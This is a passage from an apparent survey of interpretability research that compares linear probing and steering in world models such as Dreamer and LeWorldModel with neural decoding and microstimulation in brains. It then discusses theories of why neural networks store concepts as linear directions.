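The scores for the ball are more informative than those for the paddle, because a linear probe on the raw pixels also located the paddle almost perfectly but failed completely for the ball. In IRIS, the part that turns frames into tokens already reached 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer added only 0.02. The result is therefore better evidence about that first stage than about the transformer's predictions.

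The small gap between linear and nonlinear probes also depends on choosing the best layer. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, the nonlinear probe scored 0.91 for the ball in Breakout and the linear probe −0.27, which is worse than always guessing the average. In Pong, a linear probe on the same layer reached 0.95. Zhang suggests that the skip connections mix in information nonlinearly and let details bypass the bottleneck, where linear probes worked best. However, probes trained on shuffled labels scored about −0.5 instead of roughly zero, which suggests that the linear probes overfitted. The negative scores may therefore understate what a better-regularised linear probe could find.

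Zhang also added probe directions to a middle layer of IRIS's transformer. The larger the edit, the more the predicted tokens changed, with correlations of at least 0.96, and edits to the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of edits to the ball directions. These results are weak evidence for Zhang's conclusion that the model uses these representations, because Zhang measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the paddle or the ball moved the right way, and did not test random directions for comparison. Zhang did not edit DIAMOND's activations.

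### Probing and editing Dreamer itself

There is little direct work of this kind on Dreamer. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) includes Dreamer as a baseline and fits linear probes to its latent state on six tasks. The probes explained 46 to 80% of the variance in the state of the agent and the objects it needed, with an average of 68%. For irrelevant distractors, the average was 19%, but it reached 81% in one task. The probes also explained the least variance for the relevant objects in that task. This could be because the distractors took up space in the latent state, but a single task can't establish that.

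In *Reading the Room* (2026), Aadithiyan looked for a less visible concept in the GRU state of a small DreamerV3 with 12 million parameters: whether the model's recent predictions had been poor. The label for each step was whether the KL term, which measures how much a new observation surprises the model, was above its median. A linear probe predicted this with an AUROC of 0.86 on ordinary CartPole states. Its output followed a running count of surprising steps,

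C_t = Σ γ^i × (1 if step t − i was surprising, otherwise 0)

with γ = 0.95. This count explained 80% of the variance in the probe's output, compared with 52% for the current step's surprise alone. The influence of a surprising step halves after about 13 steps, so the count behaves like a push on a recurrent state with λ = 0.95. The direction was almost perpendicular to the 50 directions along which the state varied most. A method that keeps only those directions would miss it, and an SAE might too, since its training rewards it mainly for reconstructing large variations.

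To test whether the model uses this direction v, Aadithiyan removed it from the state:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Removing v lowered the probe's score much more than removing any of 50 random directions. This is almost guaranteed because v comes from the probe. If v is parallel to the probe's weights, removing it sets their weighted sum to zero for every state, whereas a random direction in 256 dimensions barely overlaps with those weights. Dreamer's own predictions are a better test, and the error of its next prediction did not clearly change in any of five training runs. Aadithiyan calls the direction causally important, but the results show only that the state carries the information and that the effect of an edit persists for some steps.

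Researchers have changed Dreamer's behaviour more successfully by editing the model itself, which differs from adding a steering vector to an activation. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* identifies small sub-networks, some with only 0.16% of the original parameters, that preserve full performance on memory tasks. A gradient-based method that uses these sub-networks changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 90% of cases on average. Unlike Bush and colleagues' work on the Sokoban player, none of these studies adds a concept vector to Dreamer's state and checks whether the imagined future or the agent's actions change accordingly.

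### Good probe scores and poor plans

A world model may be useless for planning even if a probe can read its state accurately. Kim (2026) argues for this on theoretical grounds in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, reasoning that a state can support accurate predictions of observations without preserving the distinctions that matter for choosing actions.

LeWorldModel provides an example. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained an encoder and a predictor together with the loss

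‖ẑ_(t+1) − z_(t+1)‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

where z_(t+1) is the encoding of the next image and ẑ_(t+1) the prediction of it. With the first term alone, the encoder could give every image the same encoding and predict it perfectly. SIGReg prevents this by pushing the encodings towards a normal distribution that spreads equally in all directions. To plan, the system searches for actions whose imagined final state is as close as possible to the encoding of a goal image.

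In Two-Room, an agent has to pass through a door to reach a target. Linear probes for the agent's position reached a correlation of 0.996 in both LeWorldModel and an earlier model, PLDM, but LeWorldModel planned worse than PLDM. DINO-WM, which builds on the vision transformer DINOv2, also planned better than LeWorldModel, although its linear probe reached only 0.824. A nonlinear probe reached 0.999, so DINO-WM also encoded the position, but less linearly. Maes and colleagues conclude that missing information does not explain LeWorldModel's worse planning. They suspect that SIGReg works poorly in such a simple environment because it spreads the encodings over many more dimensions than necessary.

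This can happen because the planner compares states by their distance to the encoded goal. In the corridor example, the latent state could be (x, 5c), where x is the square and c is 0 for a red lamp and 1 for a blue one. The goal image shows square 4 with a red lamp, so its encoding is (4, 0). An agent on square 4 with a blue lamp has the state (4, 5), at a squared distance of 25 from the goal. An agent on square 1 with a red lamp has the state (1, 0), at a squared distance of 9. The planner would prefer square 1 because the distance includes the lamp coordinate. A linear probe can ignore that coordinate and still read the square perfectly in both cases.

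*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) found a larger gap in Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Four versions of LeWorldModel with different training objectives had almost the same linear probe scores for the state (R² between 0.89 and 0.90), but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider probed DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel for positions and velocities. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled labels. For nonlinear probes, this was mostly 0 to 7% for positions and 3 to 22% for velocities. Velocity errors were larger in models trained on images, which have to infer velocity from several frames. They also fitted linear probes, but a poor linear score does not necessarily mean that information is missing. In an artificial test, they let a planner use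 the true simulator and passed the state through an invertible nonlinear function, which preserves all the information. Linear probes did poorly, while nonlinear probes read the state perfectly. When they added noise to the simulator's predictions, planning became worse but the nonlinear score stayed perfect.

They then supplied the true velocities to the image-based CartPole models during training. In TD-MPC2, the velocity probe's error fell from 11.5% to 1.9%, and latent rollout consistency after ten steps rose from 30% to 81%, but the reward hardly changed. In LeWorldModel, the error fell from 10.2% to 1.3%, but the reward rose only from 151 to 178, far below the 757 it earned when trained on the true state. In DreamerV3, the reward fell.

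TD-MPC2 can perform well with an inaccurate model because its value and policy outputs compensate for the model's errors, much as planning does in MuZero. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed these outputs and planned with the learned dynamics alone, image-based TD-MPC2 scored about 400 on CartPole, compared with roughly 900 for the version trained on the true state. An agent's success is therefore poor evidence that its imagined states are accurate enough for a probe to predict what will happen.

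Developers can also train a world model to be readable. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) adds a linear probe's error to the training loss of a model for a game in which a bird flies through obstacles. The bird's height, speed and angle became easier to decode, and the model's predictions drifted less at some time steps. This method requires concept labels during training and ensures readability only for the labeled concepts.

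## Decoding and stimulating brains

Neuroscientists have decoded movements and speech from recorded neurons and changed animals' decisions by stimulating neurons, even though they cannot add a readability term to a brain's training. Brains also have no residual stream and, as far as anyone knows, do not learn by gradient-based training, so reading and steering require neither. This precedent is limited, however, because most of the work uses narrow tasks with known answers, and the best steering results come from a brain area where neighbouring neurons respond to similar things.

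A brain is a recurrent network, since its neurons send signals back to one another and current activity shapes later activity. The nearest equivalent of an activation is a list of each recorded neuron's firing rate, in spikes per second. Electrodes record only a tiny fraction of a brain's neurons, whereas researchers can record every activation in an artificial network.

### The population vector

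Many neurons in the motor cortex, which helps control movement, fire most when the arm moves in a particular direction. *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* gives the usual formula:

rate = b + k cos(θ − θ_pref)

Here θ is the direction of the movement, θ_pref the neuron's preferred direction, b its average rate and k the strength of its preference. A single neuron's rate doesn't reliably identify the direction. If b = 20 and k = 10, a rate of 25 could mean a movement 60 degrees to either side of the preferred direction.

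The population vector combines many neurons. Each contributes an arrow along its preferred direction with length rate − b, and a negative length reverses the arrow. Suppose that four neurons have these values of b and k, and that the arm moves in the direction (0.8, 0.6):

| Preferred direction | Rate | Rate − b | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1, 0) | 28 | 8 | (8, 0) |
| Up (0, 1) | 26 | 6 | (0, 6) |
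| Left (−1, 0) | 12 | −8 | (8, 0) |
| Down (0, −1) | 14 | −6 | (0, 6) |

The sum is (16, 12), which points in the direction of the movement. Its first entry is the "right" neuron's rate minus the "left" neuron's, and its second is "up" minus "down". The population vector is therefore a pair of linear probes whose weights come from each neuron's preferred direction instead of a joint fit. This makes it sensitive to an uneven spread of preferred directions among the recorded neurons. With a second "right" neuron, the sum becomes (24, 12), which is about 10 degrees off. A jointly fitted probe would avoid the error by giving the two "right" neurons half the weight each.

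In the 1980s, neuroscientists at Johns Hopkins University tested the method on monkeys that reached for buttons in eight directions in three-dimensional space. The formula fitted 224 of 282 neurons. The population vector was off by 15.8 degrees on average, and by about 30 degrees with only 12 randomly chosen neurons. The method also works for hand movements. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* reports that 132 of 176 motor cortex neurons were tuned to directions of finger and wrist movement.

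Taylor, Tillery and Schwartz (2002), in *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices*, used the population vector of about 18 neurons to let monkeys move a cursor to targets in a virtual environment. The monkeys saw the decoded movement as it happened, so they could adjust their brain activity to suit the decoder. A trained network with fixed weights can't adapt to a probe in this way. Because the experiment used the decoded directions to move the cursor, the monkeys' success does not show that their own arm movements depend on those directions.

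The population vector's accuracy doesn't show what the neurons represent, either. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* argues that activity during reaching depends mainly on how one population state leads to the next, rather than on each neuron's tuning to direction. Fixed-point analyses of LSTMs describe those networks in a similar way. If so, direction may be decodable from the neurons because it is correlated with the dynamics that produce the movement.

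### Speech and cursor interfaces

Newer brain-computer interfaces use much more powerful decoders. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a man with ALS, a disease that had left him paralysed and barely able to speak intelligibly. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. The system decodes his attempted speech as follows:

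1. Every 20 milliseconds, compute a spike count and a measure of signal power for each electrode, 512 numbers in all.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, use a neural network to turn these into probabilities for the 39 phonemes (speech sounds) of American English, silence and a blank.
3. Use language models to find the most likely sentence from a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words.

The network in step 2 was at first a stack of five GRU layers. A transformer replaced it 600 days after the operation. When the man tried to say sentences shown on a screen, the new decoder got 99.2% of the words right. Part of this accuracy comes from the language models, which can correct misread phonemes, so it doesn't measure how well the network alone decodes brain activity.

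Everyday use was harder. The man produced 183,060 sentences over nearly two years and rated 53.3% of them as completely correct. He corrected another 12.9% himself and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. He often strung several sentences together, which made a completely correct result less likely. He also came to prefer mouthing words silently because it was less tiring. In prompted tests, silent speech was faster than voiced speech (50 words per minute versus 31) but less accurate (96.5% versus more than 99%).

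He also controlled a computer cursor by imagining hand movements. The first decoder was linear, and a small GRU replaced it on day 654. The average time he needed to gain control each day fell from 2.0 to 0.8 minutes, and total daily calibration fell from 16.9 to 9.2 minutes. Nonlinearity alone may not explain these improvements, because the linear decoder started from scratch every day while the GRU had learned from up to 44 earlier sessions. The linear decoder was already good enough for daily use, and a linear decoder still detects mouse clicks. For speech, Card and colleagues compared two nonlinear designs but no linear one.

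Decoding accuracy depends at least as much on the task as on the decoder. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* tested sentences that people with impaired speech only imagined saying. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, error rates ranged from 26% to 54% for two participants, including the man in Card and colleagues' study. With only 50 words, three participants had error rates of 14%, 24% and 33%. Attempted speech is an unusually favourable target because the electrodes sit in an area that controls the muscles involved, and because the researchers know from their prompts what the person is trying to say during training. These prompts serve as the concept labels, and the man in Card and colleagues' study supplied more labels in everyday use by confirming which sentences were correct.

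A low error rate computed only over the words a decoder supports can also overstate how much of a person's intended speech gets through, as Jones (2026) shows in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*. If 50 words make up half of what a person wants to say, a decoder limited to those words that gets 80% of them right conveys only 40% of the intended words. Jones proposes measuring the information a decoder conveys about all the words a user may want, including those outside its vocabulary.

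The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Davis, turned a man's brain signals into a voice without first converting them to text, with a delay of 10 milliseconds. A reanalysis raised the share of intelligible words to 94%, but outside experts still want to see tests in real time.

### Stimulating motion-sensitive neurons

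The classic steering experiment concerns the middle temporal area (MT), a visual area of the monkey brain where more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion. In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) trained monkeys to watch a display in which some dots moved together and the rest moved at random. The monkeys reported which of two opposite directions the first group was moving in by looking at one of two lights. In one session, a monkey was right 82% of the time when 6.1% of the dots moved together.

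Recordings showed that MT contained the information needed to judge motion. For 76% of the 60 neurons tested, the threshold calculated from that neuron and an imaginary partner with the opposite preference was within a factor of two of the monkey's. Destroying a small part of MT raised one monkey's motion thresholds three- to eightfold but did not affect its ability to judge stationary patterns. The monkey recovered within a week, partly through pathways outside MT.

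The stimulation experiment then tested whether adding activity would change the monkeys' judgements:

1. Find a site where the preferred direction stays the same as the electrode advances at least 150 micrometres.
2. Show the dots in the part of the visual field to which the site responds, moving in its preferred direction or the opposite one.
3. On a random half of the trials, apply a weak current (10 microamperes, 200 pulses per second) while the dots are visible.
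4. Compare how often the monkey reports the preferred direction with and without the current.

The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys. At 29 of these 30, it made the monkey report the site's preferred direction more often. Newsome and colleagues measured the size of the effect by the change in the display that would have had the same influence. In two examples, this was another 7.7% and 20.1% of the dots moving in the preferred direction. In the second case, a display with 10% of the dots moving the opposite way would have led to about the same judgements with the current as one with 10% moving in the preferred direction without it.

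The same current biased the monkey in opposite directions at two sites that were only 250 micrometres apart but had opposite preferred directions. Stimulation had little or no effect when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field to which the site responded. The eye movements the monkeys used to report their answers had no fixed relation to the direction of motion across experiments, so the current probably changed the visual evidence rather than the eye movement. These checks make this stronger evidence that the brain uses the signal than many steering results provide for artificial networks, where researchers often don't even compare with random vectors.

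Later experiments measured more than which of two answers monkeys chose. *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions* (Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen, 2003) found that stimulating MT changed how long monkeys took to decide as well as what they chose. When monkeys could report any direction, neurons with very different preferred directions jointly influenced their answers. This is more consistent with a readout that combines many neurons than with one that follows the most active group.

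An electrode is much less precise than a steering vector, though. The current directly excites neurons within about 85 micrometres of its tip, whatever they respond to, and may affect others through their connections. The method works in MT because neurons with similar preferred directions lie together in columns. In the earlier four-neuron example, adding 4 spikes per second to the "right" neuron changes the population vector from (16, 12) to (20, 12), but adding 4 to all four neurons leaves it at (16, 12) because the extra contributions cancel. If MT's neurons were randomly mixed, a current would likewise leave the population vector nearly unchanged.

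MT does not separate concepts perfectly either. Most of its neurons also respond to visual depth, and the effect of stimulation on direction judgements depended strongly on a site's preference for depth, even though depth was irrelevant to the task. Success in MT is weak evidence that stimulation would work in brain areas with less orderly layouts. But an artificial network doesn't need an orderly layout to be steerable, because a researcher can edit any combination of units, wherever they are.

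### Patterns that are hard to produce

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, asked whether a brain can produce any pattern of activity a decoder might require. Monkeys moved a cursor using roughly 90 signals recorded from the motor cortex. Because the activity of neurons tends to rise and fall together, about 10 dimensions captured most of it. The researchers call this subspace the intrinsic manifold. They then changed how activity controlled the cursor.

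Two neurons that have always fired at the same rate can illustrate the two kinds of change. Their familiar patterns are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on. Suppose the cursor's speed is r₁ + r₂ − 4, where r₁ and r₂ are the firing rates. Reversing the sign gives 4 − r₁ − r₂. The monkey can still reach every speed with familiar patterns but has to use them differently. If the speed is instead r₁ − r₂, every familiar pattern gives zero, and the monkey can move the cursor only by making the neurons fire at different rates.

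The monkeys readily learned new mappings within the manifold, often in a few hundred trials, but struggled much more with those outside it. Simons Foundation's *Neural 'Recycling' Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) describes a follow-up in which short-term learning involved reusing existing activity patterns for new purposes.

The manifold's measured size may depend partly on the experiments. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* notes that simple tasks could make neural activity look simpler than it is, although the connections between neurons could also restrict that activity. The result also covers only the activity a monkey can learn to produce within a short time. Electrical stimulation can force neurons into unusual combinations of activity, and McGrath and colleagues had the same concern about editing AlphaZero.

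### Drifting signals

A decoder that works today may fail next month. Electrodes can shift slightly and pick up different neurons, or the neurons can change what they respond to, which is called representational drift. Both problems change the decoder's input in similar ways.

Some changes are easy to correct. If the baseline of the "right" neuron in the earlier example rises by 8, the population vector changes from (16, 12) to (24, 12), and subtracting 8 from the neuron's rate corrects it. If the electrode instead starts recording a neuron that prefers "up", the horizontal entry would be 10 too low for movements to the right and 10 too high for upward ones. No constant can correct both errors, so the decoder needs new weights.

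Card and colleagues measured how much each electrode's signal rose during speech and compared these patterns between days. On three of the four electrode arrays, the cosine similarity stayed above 0.6 even after 18 months. That is fairly stable, but two patterns could still differ by an angle of up to 53 degrees. The measure also covers only the difference between speaking and resting, so the directions that separate one phoneme from another could change more.

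Their speech decoder therefore kept adapting. It rescaled its inputs using recent sentences and added a learned vector for each day, which is the same operation as steering but applied to the decoder's input instead of the brain. It also kept training in the background on sentences with known or confirmed wording, and kept an update only if it improved accuracy on held-out sentences. The cursor GRU needed less adaptation, with fixed weights and a short daily task that updated only the averages and standard deviations used to scale its inputs. This suggests that much of the drift affecting the cursor came from simple shifts in the signals, although training on many earlier days may also have made the GRU robust to other changes.

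Updating a decoder's weights may not be enough if the manifold itself moves. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* reports simulations in which freezing the model's estimate of the manifold worsened performance after a change outside the manifold, even though the decoder could still adapt. The paper proposes testing this with brain-computer interfaces.

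An artificial network with fixed weights does not drift in this way, because the same input and starting state produce the same activation, apart from deliberate randomness. A probe on an artificial network can still fail on unfamiliar inputs, but it needs daily recalibration only if the network keeps learning.

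## Why concepts are often stored as directions

Brains, image classifiers and language models differ in architecture and in how they learn, yet linear methods can read at least some concepts from all of them. There are four main explanations for this. In their strongest forms, they are:

- readout: most networks end with a weighted sum, so training favours storing whatever determines the output as directions. Earlier layers also begin with weighted sums, so the same pressure applies throughout the network.
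- data: concepts combine in regular ways. If being royal changes the company a word keeps in the same way for men and women, a network that learns these statistics will represent "royal" by the same change in both cases.
- residual stream: layers communicate by adding vectors to a shared sum, so a concept that many layers need should be a vector that each of them can add or read.
- spare capacity: a network with enough dimensions can give every concept its own direction, which prevents interference. It needs more complicated codes only when space runs short.

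### Next-token prediction and a linear readout

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) develops the readout explanation. It assumes that every word corresponds to a list of binary concepts, such as royal or not royal, and male or female. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes "royal" but not the gender, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

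The model represents each context by a vector f, its last-layer activation, and each word by a vector g, its row in the readout matrix. A word's probability is proportional to exp(f·g). When we compare two words in the same context, everything else cancels:

ln(P(king) / P(queen)) = f·(g_king − g_queen)

The left side is called the log-odds. Suppose that male words are 2.7 times as likely as female ones whenever the context leaves gender open, so the log-odds are 1. Let f be (1, 2) for a context that calls for a royal and (1, −2) for one that calls for a commoner. If g_king − g_queen is (a, b), then a + 2b = 1 and a − 2b = 1, and the only solution is (1, 0). The difference g_man − g_woman has to satisfy the same two equations, so it is (1, 0) too. These word vectors meet the conditions:

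| Word | Vector | Score, royal context | Score, commoner context |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 2) | 5 | −3 |
| queen | (0, 2) | 4 | −4 |
| man | (1, −2) | −3 | 5 |
| woman | (0, −2) | −4 | 4 |

Jiang and colleagues prove in general that if a concept's log-odds are the same for every word pair and every context that does not determine the concept, then the differences between the paired words' vectors are parallel, at least within the space that the vectors for these contexts span.

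The condition is demanding because the model in the example has to prefer "king" to "queen" by the usual factor even after a commoner context, where neither word ever occurs. Ordinary training may not ensure this. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) shows that, with fixed context vectors and enough dimensions, gradient descent matches the log-odds of words that follow a context in the training data. For other words, it only pushes the probabilities towards zero. The theorem also gives no direction for a perfectly balanced concept. If male and female words were equally likely, the log-odds would be 0 and the solution would be (0, 0).

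A second theorem concerns contexts that fix the concept. After "She is a", the probability of "king" should be zero, but a softmax never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores. To isolate this process, Jiang and colleagues assume the following:

- The context vectors are fixed, and gradient descent changes only the word vectors.
- There are two contexts, which differ only in the value of one concept and leave all other concepts open.
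- The loss is a sum of exponentials of score differences, a simplified part of the real training loss.
- Training continues indefinitely with a suitable step size.

Under these assumptions, the differences for all word pairs converge to one direction. Suppose each vector in the example has a third number, so that "He is a" is (1, 0, 5), "She is a" is (1, 0, −5), and contexts that leave gender open have a zero there. Suppose also that king − queen starts at (1, 0, 1) and man − woman at (1, 0, −1), which are perpendicular. Both gender contexts increase the third number in both differences. When the differences reach (1, 0, 10) and (1, 0, 9), their cosine similarity is 0.9999.

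Probes read activations rather than word vectors, so a further theorem covers the case where the context vectors are also trained. If all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the contexts ends up parallel to the difference between the words. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between word differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. In Llama 2, the difference between French and Spanish sentences was more similar to the matching word differences than to unrelated ones, but the alignment was much weaker than in the simulations.

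The argument does not involve attention or residual connections, so the vector f could come from a transformer, Mamba or an LSTM. Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure does not depend on the architecture. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) supports this with transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks trained to predict the same random processes. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state of the process. Linear probes recovered essentially the same geometry of these probabilities in all four architectures, but not in untrained networks.

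The theorems cover only the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a network. Lee and colleagues cite a 28-layer language model in which probes and steering for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. They consider this mismatch an open problem. One proposed explanation is that later layers can retrieve information stored as directions with little computation, because they also begin with weighted sums, but Lee and colleagues call this idea largely speculative.

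### Word vectors and co-occurrence

Mikolov and colleagues found concept directions in 2013, before transformers existed. In the word vectors of a recurrent language model, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Such arithmetic is less reliable than this example suggests. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of one collection of analogies but less than 30% of a larger one.

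GloVe and the similar method word2vec learn only from how often words occur near one another. Their vectors approximate the pointwise mutual information of two words, which is the logarithm of how many times more often the words occur together than they would by chance. In 2016, Arora and colleagues derived this relationship from a model that generates text by a random walk through a space of meanings. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues object in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) that the model treats all directions in this space as equivalent, whereas real word statistics vary much more along some directions than others.

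They instead describe each word by a list of attributes and assume that each attribute multiplies the word's co-occurrence rates by its own factor. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and a sum of contributions is a linear representation. For example, suppose that "crown" occurs near royal words four times as often as chance and near other words a quarter as often. Let "he" occur twice as often as chance near male words and half as often near female ones. In logarithms to base 2, the words have these values for "crown" and "he":

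| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Royal | king (2, 1) | queen (2, −1) |
| Not royal | man (−2, 1) | woman (−2, −1) |

The male word minus the female word is (0, 2) in both rows. The pattern doesn't depend on any particular pair. When Korchinski and colleagues removed the co-occurrences between the two words of each pair from Wikipedia statistics, the analogies worked almost as well, because many other words carry the same information.

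Co-occurrence also explains some concepts that are not single directions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) observes that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. It proves that word vectors learned from such statistics place the months on a circle. Historical years lie on a rippled curve, from which a linear probe can still decode the year. Both shapes appear in word vectors and in large language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives a similar result for categories. The strongest directions separate broad groups such as plants and animals, and weaker ones separate subgroups such as birds and fish. Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec and in the readout vectors of Google's language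 model Gemma 2B.

These derivations concern pairs of words, so they don't directly explain a direction for something like deception, which depends on a whole text. Some evidence separates the effect of the training data from that of the architecture. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues on relations such as "country to capital". A linear map from the first item's activation to the second's worked for pairs that often occurred together in the training data, but not for rarer pairs such as companies and their chief executives. The architecture and training objective were the same for both. The link with frequency is a correlation, and frequency may not be the only cause.

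Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, combine the data and readout explanations. They study linear networks without residual connections that learn about objects with two concepts, shape and colour. Their measure α is the cosine similarity between the shape direction among red objects and the shape direction among blue ones. With one hidden layer, training ends at

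α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

ν_x measures how much the inputs depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the training targets. If ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.36, then √(ν_x ν_y) is 0.3 and α is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. If the targets depend on shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α is 1 for any ν_x.

The targets matter more in deeper linear networks, while the inputs matter more with ReLU, where even clean targets do not guarantee parallel directions. The theory uses squared error instead of a softmax, so the readout explanation does not depend on next-token prediction. The theory also predicts that concept directions should be more parallel in layers closer to the output. Yang and colleagues found this in small ResNets and in recordings from macaques, where two visual concepts had more consistent directions in a later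 visual area than in an earlier one.

### What the residual stream explains

Residual connections explain only why the same probe can keep working at later layers. If later layers add a vector r to the activation h, a probe with weights w gives w·h + w·r. The probe still works as long as r changes h little in the direction of w. For example, if w = (1, 0) and h = (3, 1), the score is 3, and if later layers add (0.5, 4), the score becomes 3.5. A layer without a residual connection could instead swap the two entries of h to give (1, 3). The same probe would then return 1, although a new probe with weights (0, 1) would recover the 3.

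The concept is represented linearly at both depths in each network, but only the residual network keeps it in the same coordinates. In image classifiers, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) compared probes just before and just after residual connections and found that these connections help preserve representations across long runs of similar layers. This preservation can explain why the same probe works at several depths, but it doesn't explain why a linear probe works at any depth.

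### Capacity depends on the task

The small GRUs that repeated lists stored tokens by magnitude only when they received their own outputs as input, so limited space alone does not explain storage by magnitude. In another experiment, limited space favoured directions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained networks on sequences generated by five independent hidden factors. Representing every combination of factors separately would take 136 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance, while giving each factor its own directions would take 10. Plain recurrent networks with 32 units closely matched transformers. Linear regression recovered all five factors, and 10 dimensions captured about 95% of the variance. With 64 units, it took about 16. Even a network with enough room for all the combinations remained closer to the 10-dimensional solution.

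Directions are therefore an efficient way to store concepts that vary independently, because the number of directions grows with the number of concepts rather than the number of combinations. An ordered list takes more directions, because the same token can appear at any position and each position needs its own copy of the token directions.

### Predictions and cases

The explanations lead to different predictions for three kinds of network:

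| Explanation | No skip connections | Trained on reward | Small recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | Directions, especially near the output | Directions for what decides the next action | Directions for what decides the next output |
| Data | Directions for concepts that combine regularly | Depends on the environment | Depends on the task |
| Residual stream | Fewer directions | Directions mainly in residual networks | Fewer directions |
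| Spare capacity | Directions if layers are wide | Directions if layers are wide | More complicated codes |

The residual-stream explanation fits the cases worst. AlexNet and VGG16 have no residual connections, but weighted sums of their units identify many concepts. LSTMs and GRUs trained on reviews store sentiment along a line aligned with the readout, as the readout explanation predicts. Linear storage does not require residual connections, though they may still encourage it.

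The readout explanation applies less well to agents trained on reward. Xiao and Wilson (2026) note in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* that a linear readout can determine action probabilities as well as token probabilities. But an agent has far fewer actions than a language model has tokens. The maze solver has five, and five scores have only four independent differences, so Jiang and colleagues' argument could account for at most four directions in its last layer. It does not explain the direction for the cheese's position halfway through the network, or the Sokoban player's plans for boxes it will push many moves later. Linear probes could read and edit those plans even though the Sokoban network lacks a residual stream and has a nonlinear readout. The explanation that directions make information easy to retrieve fits this network better, because it extends its plan by computing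 weighted sums over neighbouring squares.

Even when concepts are directions, the readout and the data together affect whether an SAE finds them. In a synthetic test, Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs on the output scores of a readout that amplified some directions up to 100 times more than others. Undoing the amplification raised the average similarity between learned and true directions from 0.50 to 0.84 when the concepts had originated before the amplification, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they had originated in the amplified space.

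The small GRUs only partly fit the capacity explanation, but they may fit the readout explanation better than they first appear to. In the toy onion representation, a linear probe can read only the first token, which is also the token the network has to produce next. The published accuracies for the real GRUs are for whole lists, so we can't tell from them whether a linear probe could read the first token.

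The data and the need to read information through weighted sums explain more of the cases than residual connections or capacity do. A direct test would have to change one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

### Experiments on residual connections

The closest experiment weakens residual connections without removing them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, trained masked autoencoders, vision transformers that learn to reconstruct hidden parts of images. They replaced the usual residual update with

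h(l+1) = α_l h(l) + F(h(l))

and lowered α_l steadily with depth, to 0.6 in the last layer. Across 12 layers, these factors multiply, so less than 1% of the input's direct contribution reached the end of the encoder. The accuracy of linear probes for object categories rose from 67.8% to 72.7%. If the residual stream were the main cause of linear storage, it should have fallen.

Zhang and colleagues also added connections from the encoder's layers directly to the decoder, which let fine detail bypass the last encoder layer. On a smaller image collection, probe accuracy for the modified design was 83.6% with these connections and 61.5% without them, compared with 76.5% for the standard design. Their tests on diffusion models better isolate the effect of weakening the residual path, because the standard version already had such connections. In those tests, weakening the path raised probe accuracy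 from 72.8% to 76.1%.

A higher linear score can also mean that the layer contains more information about object categories, rather than the same information in a more linear form. Zhang and colleagues did not compare linear and nonlinear probes. They also could not weaken the connections much further, because training became unstable when α fell to 0.4 or less in the last layer.

There does not seem to be a published experiment that removes residual connections completely and measures how linear the concepts are. One that would decide the matter could work as follows:

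1. Train pairs of networks with the same data, objective, width and depth, one with residual connections and one without. Fewer than 20 layers would keep the plain networks trainable.
2. At each layer, compare linear and nonlinear probes for the same concepts.
3. Apply each layer's linear probe to the other layers without retraining it.
4. Steer with concept vectors, and compare the effects with those of random vectors of the same length.

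If residual connections cause linear storage, the gap between linear and nonlinear probes should be wider in the networks without them. If residual connections only keep layers in shared coordinates, the gap should be the same in both kinds of network, but probes trained on one layer of a network without them should fail on another layer. Repeating the experiment at several widths would also test the capacity explanation.

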